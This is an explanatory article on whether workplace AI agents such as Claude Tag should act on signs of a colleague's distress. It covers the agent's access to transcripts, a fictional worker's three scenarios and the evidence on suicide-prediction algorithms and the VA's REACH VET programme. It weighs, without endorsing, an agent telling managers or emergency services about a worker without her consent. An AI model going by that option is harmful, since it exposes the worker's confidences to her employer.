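# Should Workplace AI Agents Act on Signs That a Human Colleague Is in Distress?

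## What a workplace AI agent sees, and what it could do

A workplace AI agent is an AI system that works inside an organisation's chat, mail and files, has its own tools, and takes requests from several people. Some agents have an ambient mode, in which they follow a channel and post messages unprompted. Employers install workplace agents to track down bugs, draft documents and keep projects moving. But people at work also write about other things, and the way they write can change when they are struggling. An agent that reads a team's messages for months will sometimes come across signs that someone is in distress.

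Distress means a marked decline in a person's mental state, from strain and burnout to thoughts of suicide. Most distress does not involve suicide. Three tasks are easy to confuse: predicting suicide from patterns in data, recognising that someone is in distress, and responding to a person's explicit statement that they intend or are thinking about suicide. Prediction is a statistical problem about rare events, while recognition mostly requires interpretation. An explicit statement needs little detection, so the difficulty is deciding what to do next.

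### Claude Tag

Claude Tag, which the AI company Anthropic released on 23 June 2026, is a good example because Anthropic publishes unusually detailed documentation for it. It puts Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into channels on the messaging service Slack. According to Anthropic's *Work with Claude Tag*, anyone in a channel can type @Claude and give it a task, and the work appears in a thread that the whole channel can read. Only organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans can buy it, and it was still in public beta in early December 2026.

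Everyone in a channel talks to the same Claude. An administrator gives it its own accounts in the company's systems, and its access depends on the channel, not on who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), each private channel has its own identity, while the public channels share one. The engineering channel's Claude might be able to read the code and the project tracker, while the legal channel's Claude might be able to read the contracts.

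Memory follows the same boundaries. Anthropic has Claude keep notes for each channel, plus workspace notes that it writes from public channels and reads everywhere. Anyone in a channel can ask what that channel's notes contain and correct them. Owners, who are senior administrators, can view, edit or delete both workspace and channel notes. Channel memory "isn't organized by person", so there is no file on each employee.

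Until August 2026, Claude's ambient behaviour depended on a small classifier that looked at each new message alone and decided whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) introduced a version in which Claude reads the channel's messages together, then replies briefly, starts longer work in a thread, passes the message to work already under way, or says nothing. Anthropic grades these choices on how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is, and whether a person is better placed to respond. The worked example is a software bug. If a colleague were in distress, the last criterion would nearly always favour silence, because some person is nearly always better placed to respond. But that is little help if no person has noticed the distress.

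Automatic replies are on by default, Anthropic notes, though any member of a channel can switch them off.

According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, Claude always answers direct messages, even without a mention. A one-to-one exchange runs on the worker's own Claude account and uses whatever mail, calendar or files that worker has connected. Anthropic attributes most of the resulting work to the worker. An Owner can turn direct messages off for the whole organisation.

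Other companies sell similar products. Adapt, for example, offers a Slack agent with a proactive mode that also decides for itself when to join a conversation. *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (Nolan, 2026) contrasted Claude Tag with Salesforce's Slackbot, which then served each user as a private assistant.

### Who can read a direct message to the agent

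In its launch announcement, *Claude Tag*, Anthropic promised administrators a log of everything Claude had done and who had requested each task. By December, owners had an Activity page listing scheduled work, memory and network events, but Anthropic now states that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked". As of October, Anthropic also offered administrators no page or export showing the individual messages people send to Claude.

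Even so, what someone confides in the agent is recorded, because Anthropic keeps a transcript of every session. Anthropic treats direct messages like channel threads in this respect, so they have transcripts too. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, a transcript contains the messages Claude was shown and who sent them, attached files, earlier versions of edited messages, anything Claude looked up along the way, and everything it said and did. An employer on the Enterprise plan can read these transcripts by enabling the Compliance API, an interface that gives compliance staff access to records. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* lists legal discovery as one purpose.

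An Enterprise employer that has enabled the interface can very probably access a worker's direct messages to Claude. This is an inference, because Anthropic does not name direct messages among the sessions the interface returns. It may not hold for a worker who has connected a Claude account from a personal plan or another organisation, since the employer's retention setting already does not cover those conversations. Employers on the Team plan cannot use the interface.

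Anthropic's more public-facing descriptions are simpler. *What is Claude Tag?* calls a direct message "a private conversation", and Cat Wu, the company's head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, recommended direct messages to Nolan for "very sensitive data, such as personnel data". Direct messages are private from the rest of the channel but not necessarily from the employer, and a worker messaging the agent is unlikely to have read the Compliance API documentation.

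Claude Tag also keeps transcripts indefinitely by default, though an Enterprise Owner can have sessions deleted after 30 days or more without activity. A message that a worker deletes in Slack stays in the transcript, and if she edits a message, the transcript holds both versions. No setting deletes the transcript of a single conversation.

### How its position differs from a colleague's

A human colleague follows a few channels and skims them, but Claude can read a channel's whole history and, unless an Owner limits it, search every public channel in the workspace, including ones it has never joined. Through connected tools, Claude may also see the time of each code change and the date of each missed deadline. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends making new channels public by default, so that agents have more to read.

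All of this is text, however. The same article acknowledges that, for an agent, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist". An agent with access to every public channel sees more of a person's writing than the colleague at the next desk does, but much less of everything else. The colleague may know that the person has stopped coming to lunch, or has just been through a divorce, and the agent may know neither.

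The stored record is nearly complete, but the working agent retains much less of it. Anthropic replaces the session that follows a channel after about an hour of quiet or once it is roughly a day old, and Claude stops reading a channel's top-level messages once about a hundred have arrived since it last posted there. Claude would therefore not gradually become aware of a colleague's slow decline over six weeks, as a friend might. It would have to search the history for signs of it, and a person or a standing instruction would have to prompt that search. The record contains the material needed to monitor a worker's mood, but the product as Anthropic describes it does no such monitoring.

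The agent also works for the employer, which pays for its work in channels, provisions its accounts and writes its standing instructions. A human colleague who hears something painful over coffee can decide to keep it quiet and take the consequences, but an agent's discretion is set by its developer's training and its employer's configuration. Researchers have to measure how well current agents keep confidences rather than assume it. A chat over coffee also leaves no transcript, whereas even a kind and sensible reply from Claude creates a dated document about an employee's mental health, which could come up later in a dispute over dismissal.

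Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's agent Claude Tag "looks like just another teammate" (*Anthropic debuts Claude Tag, a more capable AI teammate*, 2026). He meant this as a reason people would take to the agent, but the resemblance might also lead them to confide in it.

### One worker in three versions

Marta is a fictional analyst on a team of ten. Claude is in the team's channel with ambient mode on, and it can read the project tracker. Only the evidence changes between versions of this example.

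In Version A, the agent sees a pattern. Marta has been posting after midnight for six weeks. Her messages, once a paragraph or two, have shrunk to a few words, and she has missed three deadlines. She has said nothing about how she feels. She may be becoming depressed, but she may equally have a new baby, a client in another time zone, a second job, or a project she can't stand.

In Version B, the remark is ambiguous. A colleague asks in the team channel who will run the spring review. Marta writes, "Don't plan around me, I doubt I'll be here by then." She may be planning to resign, expecting to be laid off, or making a sour joke about the workload. She could also mean that she doesn't want to live. Nine colleagues can read the message, and any of them could ask her what she meant.

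In Version C, Marta states her distress explicitly, so Claude does not have to infer it. Late one evening, while working on a slide deck with Claude in a direct message, she writes that she has been thinking about ending her life and has not told anyone. No colleague can see the message, and she chose to send it to the agent, quite possibly because it is not a colleague.

The evidence of distress gets stronger from A to C, but an agent that passed it on would also be breaking a greater confidence. In A, Marta has confided nothing, and the objection to acting is that the agent has been watching her. In C, she has confided a great deal to a system, and perhaps no one else knows.

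### Six possible responses

An agent that has come across any of this has these options, ordered by how much control each takes away from Marta.

1. Do nothing. The agent carries on with the slides or the tracker. The transcript still exists.

2. Answer her with care. The agent responds to what she wrote, acknowledges it and, if her meaning is unclear, asks. In a direct message only the two of them see this at the time. In a channel, the whole team does.

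3. Send her support information privately. This might be a crisis line, or the contact details of an employee assistance programme, which is confidential counselling and referral that the employer pays for. She can ignore it, though in version A she will also learn that the agent has drawn conclusions about her.

4. Ask for her consent to contact someone. The agent offers to help her reach a friend, a manager or a counsellor, and she decides whether and whom.

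5. Tell a manager, human resources (HR) or occupational health, the service that advises on workers' health, without her agreement. The recipients differ a lot. An occupational health nurse has professional duties of confidentiality, while a manager may be writing her performance review.

6. Call the emergency services. The likely result is a welfare check, a visit by police or other responders to see whether she is safe.

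Responses 5 and 6 are forms of escalation, which means telling someone other than the person concerned. The responses are ranked by intrusiveness, not merit. Doing nothing is the least intrusive response to version C, but it could easily be the worst. The ranking is also approximate. A warm reply to version B in front of nine colleagues may expose Marta more than a discreet private message would, even though the private message is ranked as more intrusive.

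The product's design makes some of these actions easier than others. None of the four ambient moves that Anthropic describes is a private message to one member of a channel, so in versions A and B the agent could not ordinarily take the obvious gentle step of messaging Marta privately. In a direct message, the agent can post to a public channel only after the worker approves. If Marta has connected her mail, an email to HR from the same conversation would go out through her own account, which would be a strange way to report on her. To reach emergency services, the agent would need to know where she was and have either a tool for contacting them or a person to make the call.

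Choosing among the options on this list means weighing a duty of care against the risk of paternalism. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to protect someone from foreseeable harm. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Escalating without Marta's agreement is paternalistic even when it is right. The usual defence is that a crisis may have impaired her ability to choose, or that the harm could not be undone. This defence has some force in version C but very little in version A, where nobody has established that anything is wrong.

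### Flags, errors and base rates

Version A also raises a numerical problem. Suppose the agent, or a program attached to it, flags a particular person as being at risk. How often such flags would be right depends on three quantities, as a non-medical example shows.

A company receives 2,000 invoices, of which 20 are forged. The base rate is the share of a population that has a condition, or will suffer an outcome, in a given period. Here, the base rate of forgery is 1%. The company buys a checking program with a sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, of 90%, so it catches 18 of the 20 forgeries. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves alone, is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the 1,980 genuine invoices, or 99. Each of these is a false positive, a flag on something or someone that is not a case.

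The accounts department now has 117 flagged invoices on its desk, and 18 are forged. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is 18 in 117, or about 15%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. The same program would be right about two flags in three if one invoice in ten were forged, but about fewer than one in a hundred if only one invoice in 2,000 were. For more than half of its flags to be correct at the original 1% rate, it would need a specificity above 99%.

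A clerk can clear a wrongly flagged invoice in a few minutes, but if the agent wrongly flags Marta, HR talks to her about her mental health when the real explanation is that she has a client in Singapore. Burnout is common enough that a decent test for it might be right fairly often. Suicide in any one year is much rarer than forgery among the 2,000 invoices, which is the main reason that algorithms built to predict suicide produce so many false positives. Version C avoids this problem almost entirely, because Marta has said what she is thinking.

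## How accurately algorithms predict suicide

In Version A of Marta's case, the agent would have to infer risk from a pattern, because she has said nothing about how she feels. Since about 2015, researchers have built machine learning algorithms to do something similar with medical data. Such an algorithm uses data to identify which combinations of facts go with an outcome, instead of applying a checklist written by a clinician. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of these algorithms, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm.

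The review counts only suicides and hospital-treated self-harm. It leaves out studies that asked people about their own attempts or predicted only suicidal thoughts. It excludes another 48 studies because they did not report enough figures to separate correct flags from wrong ones. Where Spittal and colleagues had a choice, they mostly used the results that favored the algorithms. They took each study's best-fitting algorithm and longest follow-up, which makes the predictive value look as good as it can. They rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias, meaning that the design was unlikely to distort the result. They rated 26 at high risk and could not tell for the other 24.

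Nearly all of these algorithms use health records, insurance claims or national registries. A few use clinicians' notes, but none use workplace messages. Separate research examines what those messages reveal about distress. The studies also don't test how to respond when someone says outright that she is thinking about suicide, so the results are relevant to Version A but hardly at all to Version C.

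### What the pooled studies found

Across outcomes and study designs, pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, specificity from 91% to 95%, and positive predictive value from 6% to 17%.

The 82% comes only from case-control studies of self-harm, which compare people who have already harmed themselves with a chosen group who have not. Cohort studies follow everyone in a group to see who later self-harms or dies by suicide, which is much closer to how anyone would use the algorithm. In the cohort studies, sensitivity was 46% for self-harm and 45% for suicide, so the algorithms classed more than half of the people who later died by suicide as low risk.

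For suicide, the cohort studies gave a positive predictive value of 6%, with a plausible range of 3% to 14%, so about 16 flags in 17 were wrong. These studies were mostly of patients, whose suicide rate averaged 0.7% a year, about 70 times the rate that Spittal and colleagues use for the general population.

### From a likelihood ratio to a predictive value

An employer's staff are not hospital patients, so the 6% doesn't carry over to them. The positive likelihood ratio carries over better, because the base rate is not part of it:

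positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

A test's positive likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is to flag someone who will die by suicide than someone who won't. A test with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 50% of the first group and 5% of the second, so its ratio is 10. The pooled ratios in the review ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, all below the 10 that Spittal and colleagues give as the minimum for a clinically meaningful test.

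Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this ratio into a predictive value. It is simplest in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × positive likelihood ratio

At a base rate of 0.7%, seven people in 1,000 die, so the odds are 7 to 993. Multiplying these odds by 9.9, the pooled ratio for suicide, gives about 69 to 993. That is 69 people in 1,062, or 6.5%, which is close to the published 6%. This calculation is another form of the formula applied earlier to the forged invoices.

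A flag from one of these algorithms is therefore informative, since it raises the odds of suicide nearly tenfold, but those odds are low to begin with.

### An employer with 10,000 staff

Spittal and colleagues use a suicide rate of 0.01% a year for the general population, from the World Health Organization's global estimates. At that rate, an employer with 10,000 staff should expect one suicide a year. Suppose it runs a test with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, roughly as good as the pooled cohort studies. The test flags 5% of the 9,999 people who will not die by suicide, which is about 500 people, and has a 50% chance of flagging the one who will. About 0.1% of the flags are correct. Over ten years, the employer would on average flag five of the ten people who died and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

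The table repeats the sum for 10,000 people from each of five populations, using the base rates in the review.

| Population and outcome | Yearly rate | Expected cases | People flagged | Cases among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population: suicide | 0.01% | 1 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| After a stay in a psychiatric hospital: suicide | 0.5% | 50 | 523 | 25 | 4.8% |
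| General population: self-harm | 1.5% | 150 | 568 | 75 | 13% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm: suicide | 2% | 200 | 590 | 100 | 17% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm: further self-harm | 16% | 1,600 | 1,220 | 800 | 66% |

Spittal and colleagues treat the 2% group as medium prevalence and the 16% group as high. Every row uses the same test. The 66% figure is for repeated self-harm, not death, among people who have just been in hospital for self-harm. An employer seldom knows which of its staff are in that group, and would have to obtain their medical histories to find out. For an ordinary workforce, the most favourable row is the one for self-harm, where about one flag in eight would be right.

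A better algorithm would not help much. With a likelihood ratio of 50, about five times the best pooled figure, only 0.5% of the employer's suicide flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the ratio would have to be close to 10,000. To reach that ratio while flagging half of the people who die by suicide, the algorithm could wrongly flag only about one in 20,000 of the others. Developers can reduce false positives by raising the score at which the algorithm flags someone, but it then misses more of the people who die.

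If anything, this calculation overstates the accuracy of the employer's test. The pooled studies include two Korean cohort studies of the general population, one of people attending a health check-up and one of people aged 65 and over. Their likelihood ratios were 3.1 and 3.4. At a ratio of 3, about 0.03% of the employer's flags would be correct.

A year is also a long window for an agent deciding whether to contact someone tonight. The base rate for a week is about a fiftieth of the yearly one, so roughly one flag in 50,000 would be correct, even if the test worked as well over a week as over a year. The same problem arises with patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, whose chance of self-harm is 6.5% over the first year but 2.1% over the first four weeks, when a warning would be most useful.

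### Why other reviews report better results

Ehtemam, Sadeghi Esfahlani and colleagues (2024), in *Role of machine learning algorithms in suicide risk prediction*, reviewed 41 studies and concluded that the algorithms showed "strong discriminatory power". Their headline figure, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, comes from the best single study. The AUC is the chance that an algorithm scores a randomly chosen person who came to harm above a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ehtemam and colleagues' pooled AUC was 0.77, and Spittal and colleagues found 0.69 for cohort studies of suicide.

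The AUC does not account for the base rate, so a model can have a high AUC and still produce flags that are almost always wrong. In Ehtemam and colleagues' table, for example, the Korean health check-up study has an AUC of about 0.83 and a positive predictive value of about 0.5%.

The same review reports a pooled "precision" of 91%, from three studies, and a pooled "positive predictive value" of 10%, from six, although it defines the two terms the same way and they are names for the same quantity. The figures differ because they come from different studies. One of the three precision studies was a case-control study of 902 people that compared people who had attempted suicide with psychiatric inpatients and healthy volunteers. The six studies behind the positive predictive value include large groups in which suicide was as rare as it normally is.

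The review's pooled sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 81% also imply a likelihood ratio of only about 3.6. The employer would do worse with an algorithm this accurate than with one that matched Spittal and colleagues' figures, although this review is the more optimistic of the two.

Case-control studies produce high predictive values because the researchers set the base rate. One Turkish study in the Spittal pool used blood counts to distinguish people who had attempted suicide from healthy controls. Of its 218 participants, 45% had attempted suicide, as had 83.5% of those the test flagged. The test's likelihood ratio was 6.2, which would give a predictive value of about 9% at the general population's 1.5% yearly rate of self-harm. It is also easier to tell a patient in crisis from a healthy volunteer than to predict which of a thousand unwell patients will die.

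Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* and found further problems. Developers had rebalanced the data for 41 models so that suicide or self-harm looked common during training, and they corrected for this afterwards in only one. Without the correction, a model trained this way tends to overstate everyone's risk, often badly. Some developers used information recorded up to the moment of the attempt, which nobody would have in advance. Researchers had tested only 14 models on people from outside the original data, which is called external validation. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every development study at high risk of bias.

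External validation matters because an algorithm that uses thousands of variables to analyze a few hundred deaths can fit chance patterns in the data. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, published in March 2026, compared seven algorithms on young people with depression. The complex ones, including deep learning, lost their accuracy on the external data, while simpler ones kept it.

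Some of the best-looking results come from identifying current or past suicidal thoughts and behaviour rather than predicting future ones. In *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, Somé, Noormohammadpour and Lange (2024) found a mean positive predictive value of 41% across the studies that reported one, with a range from 2% to 100%. But more than a third of the 104 studies in their review were cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers measured the risk factors and the suicidal thoughts or behaviour at the same time. A February 2026 study of bipolar disorder, *Integrating thyroid function and psychometric profiles for lifetime suicide-attempt risk stratification*, reports an AUC of 0.962 for attempts that patients had already made. The paper includes a warning to clinicians that this does not reflect "true predictive ability".

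### Clinicians and simpler models

Weak algorithms might still be worth using if human judgement is worse. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) compared 102 ways of sorting people by risk, covering 20 million people and about 107,000 suicides. The odds ratio, which is the odds of suicide in the high-risk group divided by the odds in everyone else, was 11.6 for machine learning, 4.7 for clinical judgement and 7.7 overall.

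Machine learning's advantage over clinicians was not statistically significant. The plausible range was 6.0 to 22.3 for machine learning and 2.1 to 10.9 for clinicians. The models were also exploratory, meaning that their makers tested them on the same people whose data they had used to build them. Corke and colleagues suspect that other methodological choices inflated some of the machine-learning results. Some studies, for instance, counted clinic visits instead of people, so a patient who attended often and later died could count several times.

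Using more risk factors did not reliably make predictions more accurate. The machine-learning models used 26 factors on average and the other statistical models used 6.5, but among the other statistical models, those with two or three factors did as well as those with more. Some factors had opposite effects in different models. For example, being employed raised the estimated risk in some models, and being unemployed raised it in others. In the 36 cohort studies, 2.8% of the high-risk predictions were correct.

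Previous self-harm or a suicide attempt was a predictor in 68 of the 102 models, depression in 50, alcohol or drug use in 34, suicidal thoughts in 31 and past psychiatric admission in 24. An agent in a team channel would ordinarily know none of this about Marta. Messages may hold clues that medical records lack, but that would need its own evidence, and there is no reason to assume the agent would be as accurate as a model that uses someone's psychiatric history.

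Spittal and colleagues found the algorithms no better than the older questionnaires that clinicians score by hand. Guidelines in several countries advise against using those questionnaires to decide who gets care after self-harm. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, for example, recommends that a mental health professional assess each patient's needs instead.

### The case for prediction

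Defenders of prediction accept that most flags are wrong but don't think that alone makes prediction useless. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, point out that a model's positive predictive value depends on the cut-off, and that the right cut-off depends on how flags will be acted on. A hospital deciding whom to admit should set it high. If the response is cheap, does no harm and has other benefits, a low predictive value may be acceptable.

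Suicides are concentrated among the patients whom algorithms score as highest risk. Spittal and colleagues describe a US study of mental health patients in which the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. Bossarte, Kennedy and colleagues write in *New directions in machine learning analyses of administrative data* that numerous studies find a similar concentration. If a clinic could telephone only one patient in twenty, calling the top 5% would reach nearly half of those who will die by suicide in that period, while choosing at random would reach about a twentieth. But in the same US study, only 0.3% of flagged patients died by suicide within the 90 days, so either figure alone gives a misleading picture of the model.

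Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic analysis of how accurate suicide prediction must be in US primary care for an intervention to be worth its cost. With 95% specificity, a safety plan (a written list of steps to take in a crisis) and follow-up telephone calls would be worth their cost if just 0.07% of the flags were right. Cognitive behavioural therapy would need 0.2%. By these thresholds, the test on 10,000 staff, with 0.1% of its flags right, would justify the safety plan and calls but not therapy.

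This argument shows that a 99.9% error rate among the flags does not by itself rule out acting on them. But the analysis concerned primary care patients, for whom a call from the clinic is fairly ordinary. Nobody has shown that it would be harmless for an employer to call 500 staff, nearly all of them wrongly flagged. Spittal and colleagues raise another objection, which also applies in clinics. When sensitivity is below 50%, most of the people who will die get no call, and a low score may falsely reassure the staff who look after them. The researchers would offer effective care to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm, without sorting them by risk first.

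The dispute has since moved to OxSATS, a tool that estimates the risk of suicide in the year after a person comes to hospital for self-harm. It uses 11 routine facts, such as age, sex and earlier self-harm, and gives a percentage instead of a high or low label. In 2025 Cockburn and Large, in *A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools*, ran eight fictional patients through it and warned clinicians about its pitfalls. Fazel, Runeson and colleagues, all members of the team that developed OxSATS, replied in March 2026 with *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*. They argue that critics neglect calibration, which is whether 2% of the people with a 2% score die by suicide within the year, and that a clinician should always be free to override the score.

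Fazel and colleagues also consider the alternative to these tools, which is clinicians' unaided judgement. The only study they know of that tested it after self-harm found an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance. If that is typical, rejecting the tools leaves patients with less accurate predictions. But this is one study, and the pooled odds ratio of 4.7 for clinicians suggests that they do better in other settings.

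*External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, September 2026) tested the tool on 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after self-harm, of whom 106 died by suicide within a year. OxSATS ranked patients by risk fairly well, scoring 0.73 on a measure close to the AUC, compared with 0.77 in Sweden, where its developers had built and first tested it. But it predicted about 75% more deaths than occurred, and Lagerberg and colleagues had to adjust it to the lower English rate. That error arose between hospital patients in two European countries, who differ from each other far less than either group differs from a company's staff.

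Other recent models also focus on people who are already ill. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, from November 2026, describes models for people with schizophrenia-spectrum and bipolar disorders, built on Swedish data and tested on Finnish data. In the March 2026 study of depressed young people, 20% of the highest-risk tenth attempted suicide, against 3.6% of the rest. That is a real difference, but four in five of the highest-risk group made no attempt.

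Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these findings. Seyedsalehi and colleagues identified five models that had performed well in external tests, and they say that pessimism about prediction is not based on evidence. *Suicide risk assessment*, an article from June 2026, maintains that prediction is still not good enough to be clinically useful for individuals. A trial of whether patients do better when clinicians use a model would settle the disagreement. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no such trial in 2024, though the US veterans' health system has acted on predictions.

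The disagreement matters less for a workplace AI agent than for a hospital, because an agent that notices Marta's midnight posts meets none of the conditions that even the defenders set. They want a model calibrated for the people it will score, a clinician who has interviewed the patient and can overrule the model's score, and an effective treatment to offer afterwards.

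## Acting on predictions in the US veterans' health system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has acted on suicide predictions since 2017 through its REACH VET programme (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). By late 2025 it had flagged more than 130,000 veterans, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The programme meets most of the conditions that defenders of prediction set, so acting on predictions should be at least as likely to work here as anywhere else.

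### From a risk score to a conversation

Every month, the VA runs the model on the electronic health records of everyone who has used its health care in the past two years, about six million people. The first version used 61 variables, including recent suicide attempts, certain medicines, emergency visits, and diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder. The VA then flags the patients with the top 0.1% of scores at each facility, about 6,500 veterans a month nationally. The number of flags therefore depends on how many patients a facility has, not on how many are in danger, which fixes the workload in advance.

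According to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a coordinator at the facility then opens a dashboard, identifies the right clinician for each flagged veteran, and notifies that clinician. The clinician reviews the veteran's care, considers whether to change it, and contacts the veteran. Changes might include a safety plan, closer monitoring at stressful times, or help with whatever is keeping the veteran from appointments. The coordinator and the clinician both note what they did in the veteran's health record.

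The conversation has no script. In Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, said that the clinician tells the veteran they have been identified as being at elevated risk, offers resources, and asks what the two of them could do together.

The response took much longer to establish than the model. In March 2017, clinicians tried to contact only 43% of flagged veterans. That rose to 86% by December 2018 and 99% by September 2021, when 89% of attempts succeeded.

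### The 2021 evaluation

The VA introduced REACH VET at all its facilities within a few months, so no hospital could serve as a control. Comparing veterans before and after they were flagged would also be misleading because of regression to the mean. The model flags people at a very bad time in their lives, and many would have done better over the next six months even if nobody had called them.

To get around this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, used a triple-differences design on the records of 173,313 people. They first measured how outcomes changed between the six months before a flag and the six months after. They then subtracted the change among veterans just below the cut-off, who were in the top 0.3% for risk but not the top 0.1%, and whom the programme did not flag. Finally,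 they ran the risk model on records from 2014 and 2015, before REACH VET existed, calculated the same difference between the two groups, and subtracted it from the first. The result is the programme's effect, provided that nothing else changed the gap between the two risk groups.

The table shows the calculation for suicide attempts. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of people with at least one documented attempt.

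| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With REACH VET (2017–2018) | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before REACH VET (2014–2015) | −7 | −3 | −4 |

The top group improved by 7 points without the programme, so most of the 10-point improvement under REACH VET would probably have happened anyway. The last subtraction leaves 2 points. After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues estimated 5 points, with a plausible range of 3 to 6.

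The "5% reduction" in accounts of the programme is a drop of 5 percentage points. Of every 100 flagged veterans, about five fewer had an attempt on record in the next six months. NIMH's *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports "a 5% reduction in documented suicide attempts", which most readers would take to mean that one attempt in twenty did not happen, a smaller effect. For the 40,816 veterans flagged during the study, a 5-point drop would be about 2,000 people, compared with about 800 on the unadjusted estimate of 2 points. The reason the adjustment matters so much is not obvious, since the four groups had average ages within about three years of each other and were all 92% to 94% men. The unadjusted estimate is the more cautious one to use.

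Other results favoured the programme. Over six months, flagged veterans completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments each and missed a slightly smaller share of those they had booked. They had about eight fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 people and slightly fewer emergency visits. Among veterans who had gone two years without a safety plan, the chance of getting one rose by about 8 percentage points.

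One weakness of the study is that the groups' trends in most outcomes already differed slightly before the flag, though McCarthy and colleagues describe these differences as close to zero. They could not tell which parts of the programme helped. Nearly all of them worked for the VA, so they were evaluating their own organisation's programme. One likely bias would make the programme look less effective, because clinicians who pay closer attention to a patient may record attempts that they would otherwise have missed.

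McCarthy and colleagues found no difference in suicide deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) in a comparable group from before the programme. The study was too small to detect a 10% fall in suicides, which they calculated would take about 430,000 observations. They had roughly 150,000.

### The follow-up on deaths

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, July 2025) covered a larger group over a longer period. It used 266,246 observations, with flags up to June 2021, and followed people for up to two years. It reported the result as a hazard ratio, which compares rates of death. A ratio below 1 would mean the programme was linked to fewer suicides.

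The ratio for suicide was 1.18 at six months, 1.25 at one year and 0.92 at two years, none significantly different from 1. Deaths from all causes did not change either. The two-year estimate has a plausible range of 0.68 to 1.24, so REACH VET could be preventing nearly a third of suicides in the flagged group or none at all. Detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients.

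These results don't support the stronger claims made for the programme. David Shulkin, who ran the VA's health system when it decided to use the model, told Government Executive that research had shown "a real difference" in saving veterans' lives, but neither evaluation found one. The results also don't rule out that the programme saves lives.

Outreach might reduce suicide attempts without reducing deaths because the people who die differ from those who survive an attempt. Dent and colleagues point out that those who die tend to be older and in worse physical health, and are more often male, so the same outreach may help them less. *SAFEGUARD*, a 2026 article on suicide prevention in the US military, suggests that REACH VET covers too broad a population with too varied a set of interventions. The VA recommends particular steps, such as safety planning, but leaves the choice to the clinician.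 The SAFEGUARD project instead builds separate models for different points in a military career and pairs each with its own intervention.

### How few of the deaths the model finds

A simpler reason may be that few of the veterans who die by suicide are flagged. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the first model to VA records from five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide each month. The model flagged 6,276 people a month, of whom an average of 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days. About one flag in 1,850 was correct, and 98.1% of the suicides were among people the model had not flagged.

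The cut-off partly explains this. With 6,276 flags and 179 deaths, even a perfect model would be right less than 3% of the time. Flagged veterans were 19 times as likely as other patients to die by suicide, so the model does identify people at unusually high risk. When the outcome includes attempts, 5.2% of flags are correct, but the model still misses 85.5% of cases. REACH VET was running in 2018 and may have prevented some of the predicted events, but Harris and colleagues think this made little difference.

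If clinicians had prevented all 3.4 of those deaths, the monthly total would have fallen by about 2%. Because that share is so small, the number of veteran suicides, which has barely changed since 2008, is almost no evidence of whether REACH VET works. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who cut the original model from 381 variables to 61, now favours applying a model to recently hospitalised veterans. He told Government Executive that this would reach three times as many of those who go on to die by suicide, for the same money and effort.

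### Criticism of the variables, and REACH VET 2.0

The Fuller Project, a US newsroom, criticised the first model's choice of risk factors in its 2024 investigation, *Artificial Intelligence*. Being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" raised a veteran's score, but no group of women received a similar increase. The model also treated being a white man as a sign of higher risk. It left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women and one in fifty men tell the VA that they experienced sexual trauma in the military. Disabled American Veterans, a nonprofit, had already objected to the omission that March, Government Executive (2024) reported.

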